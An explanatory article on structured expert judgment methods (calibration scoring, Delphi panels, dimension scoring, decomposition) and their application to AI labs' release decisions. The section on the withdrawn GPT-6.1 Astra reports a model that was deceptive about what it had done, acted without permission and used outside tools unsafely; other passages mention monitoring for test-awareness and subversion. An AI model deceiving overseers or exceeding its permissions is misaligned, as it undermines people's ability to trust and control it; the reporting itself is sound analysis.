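# Structured expert judgment: performance weighting, Delphi panels and scored dimensions, and their use in AI release decisions

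## What structured expert judgment is

Structured expert judgment is a family of procedures for collecting and combining experts' judgments under rules that the organisers write down before anyone gives an estimate. Governments, engineers and scientists use it when a decision depends on quantities they cannot get from existing data. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt at a standard procedure in 1975 (Colson and Cooke, *Expert Elicitation*, 2018). The Commission documented how it had questioned its experts, opened the record to scientific review, and found that the experts disagreed widely. Nuclear safety specialists later developed ways to check such judgments, and the techniques spread to volcanology, public health, ecology and investment banking. Developers who must decide whether a new AI model is safe to release face a similar shortage of data.

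### A decision short of data

The St. Lawrence Seaway is a system of locks and canals that lets ocean-going ships sail from the Atlantic into the Great Lakes. The ships also carry in foreign species, which harm the fisheries and foul water intakes. A regulator considering controls on this traffic needs to know both the savings in transport costs and the damage from these species. The savings are easy to calculate, but calculating the damage requires knowing what the fisheries would be worth today if the Seaway had never opened, which nobody can observe. A single fisheries scientist could estimate that figure from experience, but the regulator would have no way of telling whether the estimate was good.

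Rothlisberger and colleagues put the question to nine experts in a 2012 study, which Colson and Cooke use as their worked example. Each expert estimated 41 quantities that the team wanted to know, such as what the fish catch in the Great Lakes would be without the invasive species, and 13 more whose true values government agencies were about to publish. All nine had strong credentials, but their scores for statistical accuracy on those 13 questions ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team weighted the experts' answers by these scores and by how precise the answers were, and seven of the nine experts received no weight.

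The median estimates for three kinds of damage added up to $138.3 million a year. Sport fishing made up $106 million of that, with a 5% chance that the true loss there exceeded $800 million. The team dropped wildlife viewing because the experts' ranges were so wide. A single expert's guess might well have been close to the same total, and giving all nine experts equal weight produced similar medians, with ranges about a third wider. The structure gave the regulator a tested reason to believe the estimates and an honest picture of how uncertain they were. That uncertainty matters for the decision because, over fifty years, preventing further invasions was projected to be worth $1.45 billion and the Seaway's transport savings $1.41 billion, and the ranges are too wide for that difference to mean much.

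### Calibration and overconfidence

In this literature, an expert is someone whose training and work give them knowledge of the field in question, though not necessarily the ability to put uncertainty into numbers. Elicitation means obtaining a judgment from an expert in a set format. For quantities, the format is usually a set of quantiles, which are values that the expert thinks the truth will fall below with stated probabilities. For example, if an expert gives 20, 50 and 200 tonnes as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a catch of fish, she thinks the catch is as likely to be above 50 tonnes as below, and has a 90% chance of being between 20 and 200 tonnes.

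A single 90% interval cannot be marked right or wrong, since it may miss, but a series of them can be. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the stated things turn out true, so a well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals should contain the truth about nine times in ten. If only five of our expert's ten intervals contain the truth, they are too narrow for what she knows, which is what overconfidence means here.

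She might have been unlucky, of course. If each interval really had a 10% chance of missing, independently of the others, the probability of five or more misses in ten would be

P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k), summed over k from 5 to 10, ≈ 0.0016

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k intervals miss. Bad luck on that scale is very rare. With three misses the picture is much less clear, because a perfectly calibrated expert would miss three or more about 7% of the time. Ten questions will show up gross overconfidence and will often fail to separate the mild kind from chance.

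Experts are often badly miscalibrated. Colson and Cooke collected 33 professionally contracted studies from 2006 to March 2015, in which 320 experts answered test questions from their own fields. Only 87 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, the level below which statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis, and more than half scored below 0.005. Overconfidence may not explain all of these low scores, because the score also drops when an expert's estimates are consistently too high or too low.

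Good calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. If the unknown is the share of a population exposed to some hazard, an expert who answers "between 3% and 90%" will seldom be wrong, but the answer will seldom be useful. An answer of "between 5% and 10%" is far more useful, provided that the expert's intervals contain the true value about as often as the expert claims.

### Clinical and mechanical prediction

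Researchers compared experts with formulas long before anyone scored experts' quantiles. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. For each man he counted how many of 21 facts (such as the nature of the crime, age and previous offences) pointed towards a successful parole, and three prison psychiatrists judged the men's prospects in their own way. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believe this was the earliest comparison of its kind. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

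Psychologists call the two approaches clinical and mechanical prediction. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the information in their head, sometimes after talking it over with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a formula, table or threshold turns the same inputs into the same prediction every time. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 comparisons of the two in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and the mechanical method did at least as well as the clinicians in every one.

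Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business bankruptcy. They treated a difference as decisive if it was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the mechanical method, 64 were roughly level, and 8 favoured the clinicians. Those eight had nothing obvious in common. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and neither their experience nor their years of training made much difference. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, and found that the mechanical method was about 10% more accurate on average.

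That edge is modest, and nearly half the studies were ties. Still, an inexpensive rule that almost never does worse than a professional is a strong alternative, and professionals have mostly declined to use it. In the survey *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, about 10% of clinicians reported reaching a final assessment by the statistical method, while 80% weighed the data by experience and judgment. This may be because few validated, easy-to-use formulas exist for the task.

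### Collecting information and combining it

Comparing "the clinician" with "the formula" conflates two tasks, collecting information and combining it. The psychologist Jack Sawyer separated them in a 1966 review of the same literature. A person or a fixed procedure can do either task.

This separation helps explain some otherwise odd results. In 1941 Wittman built a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 items were plain facts, such as how long the illness had lasted, while others were Freudian interpretations of the patient's character. The weights were set by judgment rather than statistics, so only the addition was mechanical. Weighted by the number of patients in each outcome group, the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce come to about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the psychiatric staff, who made their forecasts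 at a conference before treatment. The staff's figure is probably too high, because a staff meeting also judged the outcomes.

So the psychiatrists' impressions contained a good deal of useful information, but the staff lost much of it when they combined those impressions. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* that the two methods differ only in how they combine information. An interviewer's subjective rating can go into a formula like any other number. In their view, experts are still needed mainly to decide which information is worth collecting.

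Some methods combine a formula with the decision maker's own judgment, which matters where people insist on making the final decision. In what Meijer and colleagues call mechanical synthesis, the decision maker's overall impression enters the formula as one more score. In their example, a job candidate earns 17 points on four measures, the highest total of five applicants, but gets an overall rating of only 2.5 out of 5. Her new total is 19.5, still ahead of the runner-up's 18, so the impression counts without outweighing everything else. In holistic synthesis, the decision maker sees the formula's result first and may then change it. Meijer and colleagues expect this to be less accurate than leaving the result alone, but more accurate than judgment with no formula, because the computed score gives the decision maker an anchor. They also expect people to be more willing to adopt it.

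Structured expert judgment can therefore apply structure to the experts' inputs, to how those inputs are combined, or to both. The main families of methods differ in which of these they structure and in the error they are meant to reduce.

### Three families of method

Performance weighting is aimed at overconfidence. The analyst mixes the questions that matter with seed questions, which are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more say in the combined answer, and those who do badly may get none. The best-developed version is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician and risk analyst, which computes each expert's weight from calibration and from the narrowness of the expert's distributions. The Great Lakes team used it. It structures both tasks, since every expert answers in the same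 quantiles and a formula does the combining. The plain alternative is equal weighting, in which every expert counts the same whatever the scores. (Cooke and his co-authors often use "structured expert judgment" as a name for the classical model alone; the wider sense takes in the other two families as well.)

Delphi panels are designed to reduce group pressure. When experts meet around a table, a confident or senior colleague can sway the others, and people who have stated a view publicly may be slow to change it. Members of a Delphi panel give their estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise, usually over several rounds. The method mostly structures how experts exchange information. The experts partly combine their views themselves as they revise, and if they still disagree at the end, the analyst can average the last round. Colson and Cooke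 advocate a rival method, but their warning that methods built on interaction can fail to overcome bad group dynamics is reasonable.

In dimension scoring, judges rate separate aspects of a case independently before anyone judges the whole. This is meant to reduce the halo effect, the tendency of one striking feature to colour a judge's view of all the others. A fluent job applicant, for example, may get high marks for diligence that nobody has checked. Daniel Kahneman had interviewers for the Israeli army use dimension scoring in the 1950s. Doctors use it in the Apgar score for newborn babies, which gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, respiration, reflexes, muscle tone and colour. The method structures the ratings but does not fix how they are combined. Apgar points are added up, while in other schemes a person or group makes a final judgment on the whole case. Decision researchers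 generally favour splitting a judgment into parts, according to *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions*, an experimental study of hiring. Whether splitting helps by itself is still disputed, and the case for it is less settled than the case for mechanical combination.

An organiser can combine the families. For example, a panel could score dimensions, revise the scores after an anonymous exchange, and weight its members by their record.

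### When the methods are worth using

Nearly all the studies comparing clinical and mechanical prediction dealt with cases that come in large numbers, such as parolees, patients and students. For such cases, the obvious approach is to record outcomes and fit a formula. Structured expert judgment is for decisions where outcomes are few or absent, which is as much a problem for experts as for statisticians. Meijer and colleagues point out that skilled intuition grows from recognising patterns in a fairly predictable environment with a chance to learn from results. An expert who has never seen how such decisions turn out has not had that chance. A committee can still write a sensible rule without outcome data, much as Burgess did when he counted favourable facts, but it will have trouble checking whether the rule works.

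Experts must also know something relevant. Colson and Cooke relay two extreme examples of subjects unsuited to a panel: the speed of light, because physicists can measure it, and the behaviour of a god, because there is no science on it. The ideal subject lies in between, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. Toxicologists could measure it in principle but may not do so in practice, and they often have results from other organisms to reason from.

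The stakes must also justify the effort. Analysts have to define and pilot the questions, train and interview the experts, and document the results. This work is wasted if the uncertainty would not change the decision.

Predictive expertise may not exist at all for outcomes that depend heavily on what people choose to do. This limit applies partly to the release of an AI model. Specialists can reason from laboratory tests about what a model enables a person to do, but credentials in biology or computer security may be little help in predicting how many people will try to misuse it, and how hard they will try.

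## How AI developers decide whether to release a model

A company that has trained a new AI model must decide who may use it, for what, and with which safeguards. A sign-off is the recorded decision by named people that a model may be released or used more widely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, when staff train and test the model in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when outsiders get access. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage, so the sign-off for public release is the last of several.

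### Three judgments in one decision

Reviewers must decide whether a model has a dangerous capability, whether its safeguards are good enough, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For biological weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sorts models into three tiers. The middle tier is for models that give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. Specialists call this added help uplift. A model might provide a lot of uplift in a laboratory test but much less in public use, because filters block dangerous questions. Some users will still get past the filters, and reviewers must decide whether that risk is acceptable.

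Test scores help most with the first judgment. OpenAI runs a set of tests before deployment and decides in advance which scores would suggest a new tier. Some of these tests can help rule a capability out, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, because the tests only approximate the real task. A low score is not conclusive either, since better tools might get more out of the same model, and OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound. The company therefore also has human experts try to misuse the model, and it uses consultations and longer outside tests. It then makes what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In Meehl's terms, this is clinical combination. As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

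OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a more mechanical approach. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared capability limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other tests. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare across laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

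On the second judgment, testers can count how often an attack gets past a filter, but only for the attacks they thought to try. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a well-off partner. Each question looks harmless, so a test that marks single answers would miss the problem. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but no score can determine what counts as sufficient.

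The third judgment depends on facts about the world as well as the model. A rough estimate of the yearly harm from one kind of misuse would be

expected harm = attempts × P(safeguards fail) × P(attack succeeds) × harm per success

minus whatever harm the same people would have done without the model. Tests bear on the two probabilities and reveal almost nothing about the number of attempts. If one expert expects 10 attempts a year and another expects 1,000, their estimates will differ a hundredfold on identical test results. Even an agreed estimate would not settle whether the risk is worth taking, which is partly a question of values. OpenAI's framework puts numbers on severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, but not on the probability of such harm that the company would accept. OpenAI does undertake to record why it finds the remaining risk acceptable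 and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, a cross-departmental Safety Advisory Group evaluates risk levels and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments. The leaders make the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. They may also adjust the company's requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise.

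The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees this work. Zico Kolter chairs it, and the Foundation has added Paul Christiano, who evaluated frontier models for the U.S. government. OpenAI reported that the committee reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model. But in the post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear how many the group sees. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a dispute about the staff who prepare the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

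Anthropic used to follow something closer to a conditional rule. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model that was far enough below the capability thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had been done. The first version of the policy had also committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers flexibility the new version's fundamental design principle.

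Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, relies on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. The policy provides for redaction and outside review of these reports. According to Anthropic's log of changes, since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects some of the company's directors, can request such a review and must approve the reviewers.

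Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds, which are test results meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the 2025 text, under which governance bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council review and approve a response plan. Test results trigger this process mechanically, but a committee decides the response, and the wording does not specify which committee.

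Legal duties in California and the European Union now back these policies, though companies still make the release decisions. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers duties under the EU AI Act. The company reports on its risk assessment for each covered model and reassesses the framework at least once a year. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as based on the idea that companies, which hold much of the expertise, should design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

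### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has published some details of one staff survey. The company's 2025 policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level, remote-only researchers. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, mostly heavy users of its programming tool. According to the model's system card, the safety report published with a model, none thought it had crossed the threshold, though two described it as a near-complete replacement for such a researcher, with important limitations.

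By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule the capability out, so Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Eleven thought this unlikely or impossible, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card's headline result was that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement within three months.

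Anthropic followed up with only the five respondents whose answers pointed towards a dangerous capability. It had a good reason to follow up, since people who misread a question should get a chance to correct their answers, but some of the other eleven may have misread the question too. Because Anthropic rechecked only those five answers, the count could only fall, and it fell from nearly a third of respondents to none. Anthropic also knew who had given which answer, and the respondents worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

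In April 2026, one of 18 respondents thought Claude Mythos Preview already qualified, and four gave it a 50% chance of qualifying within three months. Anthropic suspected that a similar conversation would lower these numbers, but it did not hold one this time.

A structured procedure would have tested the wording on a few people first, asked everyone for a probability, and given all respondents the same anonymous summary of reasons before they revised their estimates. It would also have needed some evidence that heavy users of a model are good judges of what it can do.

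More recent evidence gives grounds for doubt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed its researchers. In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not carry over directly to the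 company.

The two figures can both be right. If AI makes a share p of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/12)

which comes to 2 when p is about 55%. Some of the extra output may also be work that nobody needed badly. In an earlier and larger study, from August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 employees and interviewed 53, and they reported that 27% of their AI-assisted tasks would not have been done otherwise, according to Exame's *Melhora do trabalho de engenheiros por IA é comprovada pela Anthropic* (2025). That study was about productivity and not about a safety threshold, but it shows that Anthropic can question far more than 16 or 18 people.

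Better measurement has not settled the judgment about capability. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its current policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings and promised a separate company report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. He acknowledged that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check.

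### Safety cases and outside assessors

OpenAI now also uses safety cases in its reviews. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Writing the argument out lets critics challenge a particular step instead of the overall conclusion, but it does not set the standard for acceptable safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with posing no unacceptable risk, so developers must still make the third judgment.

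The guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026 are not a full release procedure. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards, and leave out internal and external deployment. They address how to train the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. Some of the advice consists of mechanical rules, such as stopping work when a model's recognition that it is being tested passes a set limit, or automatically pausing a training run when an alert is triggered. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

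Outsiders are starting to examine some of the evidence. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, testing claims such as that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
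- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests, which check whether models act as intended.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the agreements fall well short of it. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI described METR's assignment as less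 extensive than METR had proposed. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The critics are right that the terms fall short of the promise, though the terms do give the assessors some protection. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and this is a more serious limitation for release decisions.

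### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

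Test results probably influenced this decision more than most release decisions, because they allowed a direct comparison with a model already in use. They could show that the new model was worse, but people had to decide how much worse was too much. Altman called the decision the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. In its November post, OpenAI presented it as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. Both accounts may be true, but they make it hard to tell whether the model failed a safety requirement or was simply a poor product.

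The published policies give little detail on how individual judgments enter such a decision. The *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for advice from the Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts. It does not specify whether members record their views before discussing a case, whether they give probabilities, or what happens when they disagree. Anthropic's survey reports give more detail, including the number of respondents and the follow-up, but they do not set out a rule for turning the answers into a finding. Panels outside the companies have used more formal methods to estimate AI risk. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, for which Transluce would receive information on how test results inform release decisions.

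## Choosing the experts and wording the questions

Some respondents to Anthropic's February 2026 survey gave puzzling answers because they had a different threshold in mind from the company's. They knew the model well, so the question was partly at fault. An organiser can avoid much of this confusion by asking for a quantity that somebody could in principle observe, and by specifying its unit, date and conditions. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) includes in its definition of a structured protocol that answers must be at least hypothetically verifiable. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues) describes an exercise in which experts predicted how much bleached coral the next survey of a particular reef would find.

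### Making a vague question answerable

"Is the model dangerous?" has no unit, date or conditions. Two experts can both answer yes while one is thinking of phishing emails and the other of power cuts, and no later event would prove either of them wrong. For hacking, an organiser could ask this instead:

> Suppose 100 computer science graduates who have never worked in security each get five working days with the model, using the settings and filters planned for public release on 1 March 2027. How many will gain administrator rights on the main server of our test network?

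The experts would then answer again for 100 similar graduates who have a search engine but no AI model. The difference between the two answers is the uplift, and a laboratory with enough money could run the trial to check both answers. The question specifies whether the model's filters are on because otherwise half the panel might assume they are on and half that they are off, and the average would describe neither case.

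*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case against words like "significantly". Almost any outcome would fit a prediction of significantly more damage from cyberattacks, whereas anyone can check a predicted tenfold rise against later figures. The paper's method measures cyber risk in US dollars, starting from a baseline of the damage that attackers would do with little or no AI.

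The rewritten question covers only one kind of attacker and one kind of target, so a panel would need a set of such questions to cover hacking alone. It also leaves open whether 15 extra break-ins per 100 graduates would be acceptable. That is a question of values, which the people who sign the release have to answer. Hanea and colleagues want organisers to keep such questions apart from questions of fact as far as possible.

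A specialist who will not sit on the panel should try the questions first. If a question is still ambiguous after that, the answers may fall into two clusters, with some experts saying about 5 and others about 60, all with narrow ranges. Real disagreement can produce the same pattern, so the organiser has to read the experts' reasons before deciding whether to reword the question.

### Breaking a quantity into parts

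Few people can readily estimate the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack, but an expert may know a good deal about one part of the calculation. Murray and colleagues therefore split the estimate much like the earlier formula for expected harm, except that they estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each makes.

Multiplying the parts also multiplies their errors. If two parts are both 20% too high, the product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low. More generally, if an expert is typically wrong by a factor f on each of n parts, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about

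f^√n if the errors are independent, or f^n if they all run in the same direction.

With four parts and f = 2, that gives 4 and 16. An expert whose direct guess is usually within a factor of 3 should not split the quantity up, but one whose direct guess could be out by a factor of 100 would gain from splitting it even in the worse case, a factor of 16.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested this with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a student newspaper. Some estimated quantities directly, and others estimated parts that the researchers then multiplied together. The error ratio is the estimate divided by the truth, or the reverse, whichever is larger, so 1 is perfect. Six of the ten results were:

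| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area of the U.S. in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| U.S. bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the U.S. in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |

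Splitting a question into parts improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or above, though two of those five gains could easily have been chance. It made the estimates worse for three of the four small quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong put the typical gain on the large quantities at roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still considerable.

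The immigration estimates went wrong partly because people had to start from the population of the United States, and their median guess at that was out by a factor of about two. Their estimates of the parts also varied as much as other people's direct estimates of the total. An organiser can supply a known figure like the population, but that may not be enough. *Divide and conquer* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) did supply it, according to MacGregor and Armstrong, and found that splitting the question made no significant difference to accuracy or calibration. With splitting, people tended to guess too high instead of too low.

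Both experiments used almanac facts rather than specialist questions, so they are only indirect evidence about expert panels. They also provide little evidence about very small probabilities, which matter a great deal in release decisions. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to struggle with numbers like one in ten million, but the extreme quantities they tested were all large. It seems right to split a quantity only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or confidently than the whole, and to try more than one way of splitting it, as the review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* advises.

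When an attack involves a chain of steps, the organiser should ask what share of the attackers who pass one step will also pass the next. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 80% of the time, while the other half pass each step 20% of the time. Averaged over all attackers, the chance of passing each step is 50%, so an expert might multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and conclude that 25% pass both. The true figure is 34%, because most of the attackers who pass the first step are skilled.

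As a quick check, the organiser can also have a few people estimate the total directly. If their direct estimates differ by a factor of fifty from the product of their estimates for the parts, they have misunderstood something, and the organiser should find out what before using either figure. If the ranges for the parts are as wide as the range for the total, splitting the question has probably gained nothing.

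### Asking for a range

Experts who use the classical model usually give three quantiles, at 5%, 50% and 95%. The main alternative is the four-step format, which is common in the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi procedure. The expert gives

1. the lowest plausible value,
2. the highest plausible value,
3. a best estimate, and
4. her confidence that the range from lowest to highest contains the truth.

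With quantiles, the analyst sets the confidence level and the expert has to find a range that fits it. In the four-step format, the expert chooses the range and then says how confident she is that it contains the true value, which is probably easier.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared the four-step format with a three-point format, in which experts gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess for a set confidence level such as 80%. In two studies, epidemiologists and public health experts (21 in one, 24 in the other) predicted rates of infectious disease. In a third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Pooled across the three studies, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, an average overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval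 3.5 to 20.3).

They call this a substantial improvement on earlier research, but the earlier studies asked different people different questions. The second and third studies provide better evidence because they compared the two formats directly. The four-step format had an advantage of 0.61 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be large or close to nothing. The format takes almost no effort to use, which makes it a reasonable choice even on this evidence, but its users should still expect ranges that are too narrow.

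Since experts choose different confidence levels, the analyst has to convert their ranges before comparing them. Hemming and colleagues stretch or shrink each range in proportion to reach 80%. If an expert is c% confident, the new limits are

lower = best − (best − lowest) × 80/c

upper = best + (highest − best) × 80/c

If an expert gives 20 as her lowest value, 110 as her highest and 50 as her best estimate, with 60% confidence, the 80% range runs from 10 to 130. The method is crude. If she instead gives 5, 60 and 30 with 50% confidence, the lower limit is −10, which is impossible for a number of people, so the analyst has to cut the range off at zero. The expert also never said she believed the wider range, so it would be sensible to show it to her.

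One-off events are harder to handle. An expert can give a probability that a released model will contribute to an attack costing more than $1 billion by the end of 2028, but it is unclear what a range around that probability would mean. Hanea and colleagues suggest asking for the range anyway, because it may make experts think about how they could be wrong, and then using only the best estimate. They admit that researchers have not tested this idea enough. The classical model's guidance is against it.

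*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a more radical alternative, in which a computer program has people make a series of relative judgments and builds a range from the values their choices have not ruled out. In four experiments, the method greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight ways of asking for values directly.

Whatever the format, the analyst should compare each expert's ranges across items. An expert who always goes 20% above and below her best guess, with 80% confidence, has probably stopped thinking about how much she knows about each item. The same is probably true of an expert who is always 100% confident.

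### Choosing the panel

Organisers often start with reputation when choosing experts. *Cooke's procedure for expert judgement* lists it among the criteria for a selection committee, along with publications, awards, diversity and balance of views. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether a good reputation goes with accurate estimates.

Six workshops in Australia and New Zealand had 123 participants from fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Each group had between 13 and 25 people, ranging from relative novices to specialists with decades of experience. After brief introductions, the participants privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well each person in the group, including themselves, would do on test questions about the workshop's topic. They then answered five to ten factual questions in the four-step format, discussed the answers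 and privately gave a second set of estimates.

The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Correlations between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ran from 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops, even where most people had just met. But these ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, and none of their correlations with it was statistically significant. Those correlations ran from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, where a positive number means that people with higher ratings did better.

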